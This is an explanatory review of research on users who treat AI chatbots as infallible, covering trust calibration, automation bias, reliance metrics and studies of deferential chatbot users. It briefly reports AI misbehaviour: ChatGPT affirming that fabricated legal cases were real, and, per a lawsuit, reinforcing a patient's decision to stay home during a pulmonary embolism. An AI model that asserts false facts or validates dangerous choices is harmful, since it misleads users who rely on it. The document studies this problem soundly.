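# Users who treat AI as infallible: the signs, and the effect on trust calibration

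## What does it mean to treat an AI as infallible, and what is calibrated trust?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on text to produce text, and their wrong answers can sound as fluent as their right ones. Some users treat an AI system as infallible, meaning they act as if it could not be wrong. Researchers compare these users with an ideal called calibrated trust, in which how much a user trusts the system matches how often, and on which questions, it is right.

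In a well-known New York case, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research while representing a client who was suing the airline Avianca, and the court filings that followed cited decisions that did not exist. The ABA Journal, in *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, quotes his testimony that he believed ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He thought that a case nobody could find might be unpublished, under appeal or difficult to access. According to the law firm Hinshaw's *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT*, Schwartz tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it answered that they were.

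This testimony came from a man facing sanctions, and the court did not simply accept it. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), the Southern District of New York faulted the lawyers for standing by the fake cases even after judicial orders had questioned them. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the court found bad faith, including "conscious avoidance", which roughly means taking care not to learn what one suspects. A lawyer who cannot imagine that the AI is wrong may file the same brief as one who would rather not find out.

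"Refusing uncertainty" can mean at least three things here. The first is denying that the AI can err, as Schwartz claimed to have done. Some library users seem to do this too. Slashdot's *Librarians Are Being Asked To Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, which summarises a report by the news site 404 Media, mentions a survey in which patrons became defensive when librarians told them that books recommended by an AI did not exist. The second is dismissing the AI's hedges, words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" that signal doubt, or ordering the chatbot to leave them out. The third is failing to suspend one's own judgement. People with a chatbot at hand may stop declining to answer questions they don't know enough about.

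These attitudes often occur together, but someone can hold one without the others. A user who forbids hedges may check each answer carefully and only be tired of seeing a stock disclaimer on every reply. Another may read the hedges closely and agree that the system makes mistakes, yet never end a conversation at "I don't know" because there is always an answer on the screen. Only the denial is a belief in infallibility, meaning that the user gives no real weight to the possibility that the answer is wrong. Even this is hard to identify, since a person can agree that "AI makes mistakes" in general but give that no weight when judging a particular answer.

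### Trust, reliance and belief

Much of the vocabulary comes from earlier research on autopilots, alarms and factory controls. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is a behaviour. With a chatbot, trust is expecting the answer to be right, and reliance is acting on it.

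Lee and See use a model from social psychology to distinguish belief, trust and reliance. In this model, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Belief in infallibility is a belief, trust is an attitude, and reliance is a behaviour. Other factors, such as workload, lack of time and the user's confidence in their own skill, also affect whether belief leads to reliance. Lee and See define trust as applying to situations in which something can go wrong. Oddly, this implies that users who think the machine cannot err are, from their own point of view, not in a situation that calls for trust, because they see no risk.

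Trust and reliance don't always go together. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but relies on the advice because it still looks like the best option available. A customer can also trust an adviser in general and turn down one particular recommendation.

Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described much the same errors as misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped, and they said false alarms were a common cause. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people who still have to work with the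 system. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers.

Automation bias, a related idea, is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over other evidence, including what one can see for oneself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe two forms: errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. One of their cases involves no AI. The UK Post Office used a faulty accounting system, and 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, faced wrongful prosecution for embezzlement. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to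 a myth of "infallible systems". Someone who believed the software could not be wrong would take a shortfall it reported in error as evidence that the sub-postmaster had stolen money.

Even so, overreliance does not show that a user believes the system infallible. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that people also rely on a system to save time, to reduce their workload or to find out what it can do. Some simple arithmetic separates the possibilities. Suppose the user thinks an answer has probability *p* of being wrong, a mistake would cost them *L*, and a check that would catch the mistake costs *c* in time and trouble. Checking is worth it when

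*p* × *L* > *c*.

A user with high trust has a small *p*, so they skip checking a film's release date but check a drug dose. A user who is saving effort has a large *c*, and will check if checking becomes quick or the stakes rise. There is some evidence that people respond this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, reports that people overrely less when a right answer is worth much more to them. For example, they overrely less when they want to avoid sending an unprofessional email to a boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. A user acting from habit doesn't weigh any of this, though they might if someone interrupted them. For a user who believes the AI is infallible, *p* is zero, so the left-hand side is zero whatever the stakes, and even a two-second check seems wasteful.

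That makes belief in infallibility different in kind from very high trust, though the two look identical on most days. (Psychologists also study a neighbouring set of beliefs, the perfect automation schema, with high expectations and all-or-none thinking as its two proposed parts.)

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of several parts of Lee and See's account of appropriate trust. They use the word narrowly, to mean the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.

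Resolution is how finely a user's trust tracks differences in an AI's capability. Suppose a chatbot is right 99 percent of the time when it translates menus and 50 percent of the time when it cites obscure court cases. A user who expects it to be right 80 percent of the time on menus and 75 percent on court cases has poor resolution, because their expectations differ by only 5 points when the chatbot's accuracy differs by 49.

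Specificity describes what a person's trust applies to. A person with high functional specificity trusts different functions to different degrees, such as the translation more than the citations, while a person with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole product. Temporal specificity describes whether trust follows changes in the system's performance from one moment or situation to the next, or only its long-run record. A chatbot user would need high temporal specificity when the company replaces the underlying model, or when a conversation drifts from a common topic to a rare one.

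A user who treats an AI as infallible may still be fairly well calibrated in the narrow sense. If the system is right 99 percent of the time, total trust is off by only one percentage point. But the user's trust has the worst possible resolution, because it stays at the maximum whatever the task. How much this matters depends on what the user could have done if they had doubted an answer.

### One hundred questions

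Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. This figure is only an illustration, since real error rates vary a lot by system and type of question. Three people use the AI. Without it, each would get 60 of the 100 right. For simplicity, assume they are equally accurate on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong.

The deferential user follows every answer. They accept all 10 errors and finish with 90 right answers.

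The random doubter has learned that the AI is right 90 percent of the time, so they follow 90 of its 100 answers. Their overall level of trust matches the AI's accuracy, but they don't know which 10 answers to reject and pick them at random. On average, 9 of the 10 they reject were right, and they still accept about 9 of the AI's 10 errors. On the 10 questions where they use their own judgement, they get about 6 right. Added to the 81 correct answers they accepted from the AI, that makes about 87, which is worse than the 90 they would get by blind deference.

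This does not depend on the particular numbers. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the user alone with probability *q*, and the user follows a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the answers, the final accuracy is

*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *q*.

When *a* is larger than *q*, doubting answers at random lowers the expected number of right answers. Here, each answer set aside lowers it by 0.3, so setting aside ten lowers it by three. Drawing on earlier work on automation, Schemmer and colleagues likewise argue that if the machine's errors are random and nobody can detect them, a person who cares only about performance should always follow a machine that is better than they are on average and never follow one that is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some of the errors follow a pattern that people can detect.

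A user who falsely believes the AI is never wrong can therefore get better results than one who correctly believes it is wrong a tenth of the time but does not know how to use that knowledge. But a user who always defers to the AI can never do better than it does, and counting mistakes treats them all as equal, when one wrong drug dose may matter more than nine wrong film dates.

The discerning user also sets aside 10 answers, but 8 of them are wrong. They accept 2 errors and reject 2 right answers, finishing with 94 right: 88 accepted from the system and 6 they work out themselves. Unlike the random doubter, they have discrimination, the ability to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones. AI errors may well fall on questions that people also find hard, but the discerning user still does better than the deferential one if they get more than 2 of the 10 set-aside questions right.

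*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and distinguishes losses caused by relying at the wrong rate from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. The random doubter and the discerning user both follow the AI 90 percent of the time, so the gap of 7 right answers between them comes entirely from the random doubter's failure to tell cases apart. Telling the random doubter to trust the AI a little more or less would not close that gap.

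### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measures are overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a user follows, and underreliance, the share of its right answers that the user rejects. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance. Some also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer, but those counts don't depend on whether the AI was right.

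Schemmer and colleagues object that even the plain shares can mislead, because a user who ends up with the AI's answer may already have held it. The random doubter, for example, sets aside about 9 right answers but reaches the same answer unaided on about 5 of them, so a researcher who saw only the final answers would record about 4 rejections instead of 9.

The same doubt applies to real cases. Yarza Navarro-Schär's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor* describes a lawsuit by a Florida pastor who went into intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism in July 2025. According to the suit, ChatGPT had repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and reinforced his decision to stay at home, while people around him urged him to go to the hospital. Yarza Navarro-Schär interprets this as overtrust, and it may well be. But if the pastor was already inclined to stay at home, it is hard to tell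 how much he relied on the chatbot and how much he just agreed with it.

The usual remedy is to make people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), an earlier paper from Schemmer's group, proposed two ratios based on this sequence, both of which exclude cases where the AI's advice matches the person's first answer.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often the user switches to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

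Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of questions on which the user kept their answer, out of those where the user was initially right and the AI was wrong.

A perfect user scores 100 percent on both. In the example, the user starts wrong and the AI is right on 36 questions (40 percent of 90), and the reverse holds on 6 (60 percent of 10). On average the three users come out like this:

| User | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | RAIR | RSR | Final right answers |
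|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90 |
| Random doubter | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 87 |
| Discerning | 20% | 2% | 98% | 80% | 94 |

The ratios also limit harm to cases where the AI's advice led the user to drop a right answer for a wrong one. The deferential user accepted 10 errors but would have got 4 of those questions wrong anyway, so only 6 count as harm. Schemmer and colleagues think this distinction matters ethically, because misleading someone who had the right answer is different from failing to help someone who didn't.

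RSR is calculated from only 6 of the 100 questions here, and with an AI that is right 99 times in 100, it would be calculated from fewer than one. The more accurate the AI, the more questions a researcher needs to detect overreliance, unless the researcher plants errors on purpose. The procedure also differs from ordinary use. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, people committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas most people open a chatbot because they have not worked out an answer yet. Of the 22 studies, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers.

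These measures are even harder to apply to chatbots. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, most of this work treats reliance as accepting or rejecting a single answer, but an LLM's reply can be partly right, and a question about a career or a relationship may have no agreed right answer to score the reply against.

These numbers also do not measure what the user believes. A user could have an RSR of zero because they think the machine cannot err, because they are in a hurry, or because they suspect there are mistakes but cannot find them. Adding a trust questionnaire does not resolve this ambiguity. Raees and Papangelis warn that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

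## Which beliefs mark a user who thinks the system cannot be wrong?

The best-studied candidate is the perfect automation schema, a set of expectations about how well machines work that a person brings to a new situation. The idea grew out of experiments around 2000 in which American students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs.

In an experiment described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students saw about 200 photographs of army terrain, each for about three-quarters of a second. Roughly half of the photographs had a soldier in them, so random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. Some students expected help from a computer program that looked for suspicious contrasts, and others expected to see a previous participant's answers. The experimenters warned both groups that their helper was not perfect. The students then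 estimated how many mistakes the helper would make in 200 photographs. On average they predicted 14 for the program and 46 for the person, which means they expected the program to be right 93 percent of the time and the person 77 percent.

Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that many people predict "nearly perfect" performance from automated aids. The students in their study expected, on average, that the program would be right 93 percent of the time, or fail on about one photograph in 14. "Nearly perfect" seems a generous description of that. The average student did not think the program infallible, though a few may have.

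High expectations did not always lead students to rely on the program. In related experiments, students answered first and then saw the program's answers. At the end, they chose whether a reward of cafeteria coupons would depend on their own answers or the program's. Even among students who had learned that the program did far better than they did, 81 percent chose their own.

The group later proposed the perfect automation schema to explain why people can rate machines above human helpers yet be more likely to reject a machine's help. People expect machines to be perfect but know that humans slip up, so a machine's mistake reduces trust more than a colleague's does. In later soldier-spotting studies, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) found that students trusted the program at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted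 even reliable versions unless they had an explanation of why it might err.

It is easier to see why the fall should be so steep with some made-up numbers. Ana and Ben both expect a program to be right 97.5 percent of the time. Ana thinks machines either work or they don't. She is 95 percent sure that this one works, in which case it never errs, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is broken and right only half the time. Her expected accuracy is

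0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

Ana takes a single mistake as proof that the program is broken, so her estimate of its accuracy drops to 50 percent. Ben thinks good programs make occasional mistakes, and he holds his opinion about as firmly as if he had seen 39 right answers out of 40. One more wrong answer makes that 39 out of 41, so his estimate drops only to about 95 percent.

Ana accepts that the program could be broken, so a mistake can change her mind. A user who ruled that out would have to explain the mistake some other way, as Schwartz did when he supposed that cases nobody could find might be unpublished. The schema therefore fits people who stop trusting the system at the first visible error better than people who keep trusting it after several.

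### Measuring the schema

Researchers discussed the perfect automation schema for more than a decade before they had a way to measure it in individuals. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) presented a questionnaire that measures high expectations and all-or-none thinking. People with high expectations agree with statements such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." All-or-none thinking is the belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, as in the statement "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

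Merritt's team tested the questionnaire in two studies. Participants filled it in, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted them. Their answers grouped into the two intended parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, and both were distinct from a general readiness to trust machines. The two parts were only weakly related, so someone could score high on one and low on the other. All-or-none thinking predicted how far trust fell after an error, but high expectations did not. The team suggested that all-or-none thinking might be the real schema.

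Lyons and Guznov (2019), in *Individual differences in human–machine trust*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They saw more promise in high expectations of automation than in all-or-none thinking, because in all three of their studies people with high expectations trusted the machine more, while all-or-none thinking had no such positive relationship with trust. Two of the studies used a simulator in which people worked with a robot. The third was a survey of F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when a jet is about to fly into the ground.

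These results are compatible because Merritt's team predicted how far trust would drop after an error, while Lyons and Guznov predicted how high it was. Ana's all-or-none thinking makes no difference to her trust until the program makes an error. *Trust in the Danger Zone*, a study of people working with robots that assess threats, also fits this pattern. It found that all-or-none thinking was among the most robust predictors of lower trust, and its explanation is that the trait lowers trust when the machine makes errors.

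All-or-none thinking is a poor sign of belief in infallibility, because a person can firmly agree that a machine that errs is broken and also think that most machines are broken. High expectations are a better sign, since someone who strongly agrees that automation can "always" be counted on has more or less stated the belief.

Few people seem to believe that a system cannot be wrong. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave the questionnaire to 475 people online, who answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average for high expectations was 2.65, on the "disagree" side of the midpoint. A score of 4, which would mean agreeing on average, was about two standard deviations higher, so probably only a few percent reached it. The same people averaged 3.92 on general readiness to trust machines, so most of them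 were willing to trust machines without thinking that machines are always right.

The 2019 sample also revealed weaknesses in the questionnaire. Answers to items within each part were not consistent enough, and the two parts had a correlation of 0.60, although they were nearly unrelated in one of the 2015 samples. It is still unclear whether the parts measure two beliefs or two sides of one.

### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

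Experiments that compare trust in machines with trust in people cast doubt on the claim that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they have seen them work or learned about their abilities. Researchers still repeat this claim; *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* does so and offers the early trust in ChatGPT as an example.

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three online experiments. Participants judged loan applications, estimated how much of a simulated X-ray looked suspicious, or estimated how much of the material in a chemical container was reactive. Each participant got advice from an adviser described as an AI, an older kind of decision-support program or an experienced colleague, and was told that this adviser was more than 90 percent reliable. For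 half of the participants, one of the ten recommendations was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt.

In all three experiments, people trusted the human most. Average trust on a 0–100 scale was 85 for the human colleague and 76 for the AI with loans, 83 and 66 with X-rays, and 79 and 67 with chemicals. After the mistake, people were no harsher on the machines than on the human. Rieger and his co-authors called this an "imperfect automation schema".

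Participants also underestimated how reliable their advisers were. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that this common tendency may come from the perfect automation schema, because people who expect no errors react strongly when they see one. Reactions to errors cannot be the whole explanation, since people in the loan experiment who saw ten correct recommendations out of ten still rated their adviser's reliability at 86 percent on average.

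The problem with using these averages to study people who think a machine cannot be wrong is that the researchers probably excluded any such participants. They removed everyone who followed the obviously wrong advice exactly, which was 77 of the 450 people who received such advice, or about 17 percent. This was a reasonable check for their purposes, because they could not tell overtrust from inattention.

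A follow-up experiment helps explain why the early studies got different results. In the soldier experiments, the human helper was another student, whereas Rieger's participants had an experienced colleague. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated X-ray task and described the adviser as an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most, then the AI, then the novice. Each adviser made a run of mistakes and then recovered, and people forgave all three about equally.

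The soldier and X-ray experiments agree fairly well. People expect a machine to do better than an amateur and worse than an expert, so they don't expect perfection. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey from November 2026, suggests the same is true for newer systems. Across scenarios from everyday life and work, average trust was 3.41 for human workers, 3.43 for teams of humans and AI, and 3.02 for AI agents working alone, though some experiments with LLM advisers have found more trust in the AI than in humans. These results don't rule out a minority who expect perfection, but researchers and designers should not assume that a typical user does.

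### Complacency, objectivity and the wish for an answer

Other questionnaires measure the belief less directly. Several researchers have tried to measure how prone people are to complacency, which in automation research means failing to watch a system closely enough. The standard scale, from 1993, mostly covers trust in particular machines, and some of its items concern video recorders and library card catalogues. In 2019, Merritt and colleagues wrote a replacement with separate items on handing work to automation and on monitoring it.

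The team also asked its 475 respondents to imagine being very busy and to say how often they would check on an automated system in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. The table shows how each scale correlated with these answers. A negative number means that people with higher scores intended to monitor less.

| Scale | Example of an item | Correlation with intended monitoring |
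|---|---|---|
| Monitoring attitudes (new) | "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time" | −0.38 |
| High expectations | "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" | −0.25 |
| Readiness to trust machines | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" | −0.15 |
| All-or-none thinking | "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" | −0.09 (not significant) |
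| 1993 complacency scale | "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Handing over work (new) | "Automation should be used to ease people's workload" | −0.07 (not significant) |

The top result is less impressive than it looks, because people who call monitoring a waste of time will almost certainly say they would do less of it. The result for high expectations is more informative. People who thought they could always count on automation planned to check it less, which makes sense if they saw little chance of catching an error. When the team analysed the older scales together, high expectations was the only one that clearly predicted intended monitoring.

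The machine heuristic, named by the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar, is a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are objective and accurate because they are machines. It may explain why participants in the 2022 experiments were more willing to be judged by a machine than by a human, even though they trusted the human colleague most as an adviser. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to let the adviser alone decide on their loan averaged 3.7 for the AI, 3.9 for the older program and 2.8 for the human. Rieger and his co-authors suggest that people being assessed value a machine's consistency and lack of personal bias.

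A system can be objective but inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to everyone's weight. A user who praises a chatbot for being neutral may still expect it to get facts wrong. The machine heuristic therefore marks a belief in infallibility only when the user concludes that the chatbot must be right because it has no reason to lie.

Need for closure is a personal trait that involves no belief about machines. Psychologists use the term for a wish to have a definite answer, almost any answer, rather than remain uncertain. People with a strong need for closure tend to seize on the first answer that seems good enough and stick to it. When they use a chatbot, the first answer will often be the chatbot's, and they may ignore its hedges because the hedges reopen a question they wanted settled, even if they don't think the chatbot is infallible. If an experimenter makes people answer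 before they see the AI's advice, the same trait could even work against the AI, since people may stick to their own answer. A high score therefore suggests that someone dislikes uncertainty, whatever they believe about the AI.

### From answers to behaviour

All of the correlations in the table are with what people said they would do. Even so, high expectations accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in intended monitoring (0.25 squared). Part of the reason is noise in the measurements. Psychologists correct for this by dividing a correlation by the square root of the two scales' reliabilities multiplied together, which here gives

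0.25 / √(0.69 × 0.82) ≈ 0.33,

or about 11 percent of the variation. That is a real link, but far too weak to pick out which individuals will stop checking.

Better wording has not improved the schema questionnaire's predictions much so far. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues wrote an updated version whose items were more consistent with one another. It predicted people's intentions to rely on a system, and how trustworthy they thought it was, about as well as Merritt's original did. If noise were the main problem, the updated version should have predicted these better.

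There is less evidence on what people actually do. In an experiment on national security decisions, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) compared a score for trust in AI with how often people changed their answers after seeing an algorithm's advice. The relationship was not a straight line. People with the lowest trust tended to resist the advice and paid less attention to how much confidence the algorithm deserved. The trust score was based on reactions to statements about AI in general, and 36 percent of respondents agreed that AI is "sinister". Someone can find AI sinister and still think its answers are nearly always right, so a low score on such an index does not rule out a belief that AI is infallible.

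Widely used trust questionnaires also obscure the belief that a system cannot be wrong. The 19 items in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) include "The system might make sporadic errors." A user who strongly disagrees with that comes close to calling the system infallible. But other items cover matters such as whether the developers are trustworthy and whether the user knows similar systems, so a total score would hide the one answer that reveals this belief.

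None of these questionnaires has items on whether a chatbot is all-knowing or always right. Most are about "automation" or "the system", and someone who answers with an autopilot in mind may feel quite differently about a program that gives medical advice. Items about the task just completed come closer to measuring this belief. *It makes you think* (2025), a study of AI-assisted knowledge work, had participants rate the statement "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong." A user who gives no weight to error should disagree, whatever they think of AI in general. But someone who was in a hurry might also disagree, and someone who never considered error during the task may think of it on reading the statement and then report having considered it earlier.

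## Which words and actions reveal the belief?

Some users tell the AI that it knows best. They say this unprompted in chatbot conversations, whereas questionnaires record what people say about themselves when a researcher asks.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025 for statements like this. They mainly studied disempowerment, their term for when a user comes away with false beliefs, with moral judgements that are not really their own, or having acted against their own values. They expected this to be more common among users who showed authority projection, which means treating the AI as an authority whose judgement is better than one's own. They also tracked three other risk factors: emotional attachment, dependency and vulnerability (being in a crisis, for example).

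To protect users' privacy, language models did the reading. A small one, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical work, and kept 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these from "none" to "severe" on each scale. For authority projection, the levels were:

| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer, disagreeing freely | "That's an interesting take, but I disagree" |
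| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than the user | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

### What users say

The rating instructions count only explicit statements. A user who asks for advice 20 times and follows it every time, but never says that the AI's judgement is better, is rated "none". So is someone who tells the AI to act as an expert lawyer, because that is an ordinary way to write a prompt.

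This rule stops the rater from guessing at people's thoughts, but it misses users who believe the AI is infallible without saying so. Someone who assumes the AI is right has little reason to announce it. The lawyer Steven Schwartz, for example, could have asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real and believed the answer without writing anything deferential.

The rule also flags people who don't believe the AI is infallible. "You know better than me" compares the AI with the user, and it can be true, as it would be for all three users in the earlier example of 100 questions. A belief in infallibility is about the AI alone. "You're always right" is closer to that belief, but the instructions put both phrases at the same level, so the final rating doesn't show which one a user said.

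To see what roles users gave the AI, Sharma and colleagues had a model describe the behaviour in each conversation and then grouped similar descriptions. In 539 conversations, the most common role was expert, mentor or adviser, with titles such as "Sensei" and "Maestro". Some users made the AI their owner or master. Smaller numbers treated it as a spiritual figure ("goddess", "Lord") or as a parent or partner ("Daddy", "husband"). The terms in quotation marks come from the group descriptions and illustrate what users wrote, but they are not exact quotations.

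Users can address an AI with great deference without believing it is infallible. Members of one group called the AI "boss" or "Guru" and wrote things like "your decisions are ORDERS", but many of them still occasionally pushed back on its recommendations or corrected its errors. Those who corrected it believed it could make mistakes.

Role play is another problem, because the group that called the AI "Master" included creative role play and pet-play scenarios. In 15 to 20 cases, the tribute was a line such as "Problem solved, my master" in code or in the AI's own reply. The model has instructions to ignore role play when it rates false beliefs and dependency, but not when it rates authority projection.

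### How common and how reliable are these ratings?

Authority projection occurred in about 1 in 3,900 interactions, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, compared with 1 in 1,200 for attachment, 1 in 2,500 for dependency and 1 in 300 for vulnerability. The vulnerability figure matches the paper's rate for severe vulnerability, so the other figures are probably for the severe level too. In a sample of this size, 1 in 3,900 is about 385 conversations.

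The rate may have been rising. Sharma and colleagues also rated more than 500,000 older conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had given a thumbs up or down. Moderate and severe ratings for the risk factors as a whole became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The team could not tell why. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in the AI, or different people may have started giving feedback.

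To check the model's accuracy, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven of the study's scales, for a total of 350 ratings. The model gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The model matched the person's rating exactly more often on authority projection than on most of the other scales.

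The model's most visible mistake was to reverse the hierarchy when users made the AI call *them* "Master" or act as their servant. The instructions were to rate these conversations "none", but the model flagged so many that they formed the second most common of the five roles.

When the thing being counted is rare, even a small error rate can distort the total. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in every 500 of the 110,233 conversations it read closely, that would produce about 220 false cases, more than half of the total of roughly 385. A check on 50 conversations could easily miss an error rate that low. The first filter also missed real cases, throwing out about 9 percent of the conversations that had a moderate or severe risk factor in a separate test. The figure of 1 in 3,900 is best read as a rough indication that open, extreme deference is unusual on Claude. This method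 cannot measure how many users silently assume that the AI is right.

### Do deferential words go with harm?

Indirect evidence suggests that authority projection is linked to actual disempowerment. Among conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as having at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, signs that it had happened, such as acting on a false belief or expressing regret, became more common as authority projection increased. Of the four risk factors, authority projection and attachment had the strongest links to these signs. Some users, for instance, sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had written and came back to say "it wasn't me".

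These signs were very rare. Users seemed to have adopted and acted on false beliefs in 0.048 percent of all conversations, and to have taken actions they regretted in 0.018 percent. Anthropic says in its account of the research that it cannot directly confirm harm because it sees only snapshots of people's interactions. Regret is an especially poor sign for identifying users who treat AI as infallible, because someone who still thinks the AI was right has nothing to regret. Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs went on believing them.

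Authority projection also correlated with a higher *potential* for disempowerment, partly because the definitions overlap. For example, "I trust your judgment more than mine" would count both as authority projection and as a sign of severe potential, because the user puts the AI's moral judgement above their own. The link with signs of actual harm is less circular, but the same model rated authority projection and harm from the same text, and longer conversations give users more chances to defer and to express regret.

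### What overreliant users do

Actions have an advantage over words, because an experimenter can plant errors and see who catches them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 participants from two universities, whose average age was 22. The participants worked with a chatbot on three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

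- **Survival ranking.** Participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a disaster on the moon or in a desert. They did one ranking with the chatbot and one without. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and made up reasons for it. It put a box of matches third for survival on the moon, where the experts had put it last.
- **Summary.** Participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The chatbot's version contained 11 factual errors.
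- **Trip planning.** Participants planned a visit to Copenhagen and could search the web. The chatbot had 20 planted errors to offer, such as wrong admission prices.

For the summary and the trip, a participant's overreliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in their final answer. For the ranking, the score was how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension recorded participants' mouse and keyboard activity, including scrolling, copying, pasting, deleting and pausing for more than three seconds. The team split these records into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and represented each action as 37 numbers, which encoded its type, its time, the page it happened on and details such as the length of the pasted text. A neural network learned to compress each window into 64 numbers and rebuild the original sequence from them. Windows with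 similar numbers contained similar behaviour, so a clustering program could group them without anyone deciding in advance what to look for.

This produced 154 clusters. The team kept the 54 whose members had similar overreliance scores in the data used for training and in data held back for testing. In 18 of these, the scores were significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data. The other 36 showed no clear difference, so most of the habits the method reliably identified had no visible link to overreliance.

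Liu and colleagues identified five patterns by looking at typical windows from the clusters. In trip planning, overreliant participants copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, often in whole paragraphs, and did not edit it. Participants who avoided the errors pasted one to three times a minute and often changed the wording afterwards.

Participants working on summaries showed a similar contrast. Overreliant participants scrolled quickly to an obvious place, such as the start of the article or the answer box, and copied or pasted a long block. More careful participants went to particular words and changed them.

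In the survival ranking task, seven overreliant participants in one cluster rechecked the chatbot's answer for each item they ranked, switching pages three or four times in ten seconds. Another 17 participants, with low overreliance, read the answer and then ranked several items in a row on their own.

Careful reading at the start was a sign of low overreliance in the summary and trip tasks. About 16 or 17 seconds in, participants with low overreliance were scrolling slowly through the instructions or the article and hadn't turned to the chatbot. Several said afterwards that they had begun with their own ideas, and one described having "a rough outline in my mind".

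Some of these results are nearly true by definition. The scores for the summary and the trip are counts of planted errors in the final text, so a person who pastes a paragraph without editing it also pastes any errors in it. In these tasks, unedited pasting is both a sign of overreliance and the way it happens, but it is little evidence of why the person didn't edit.

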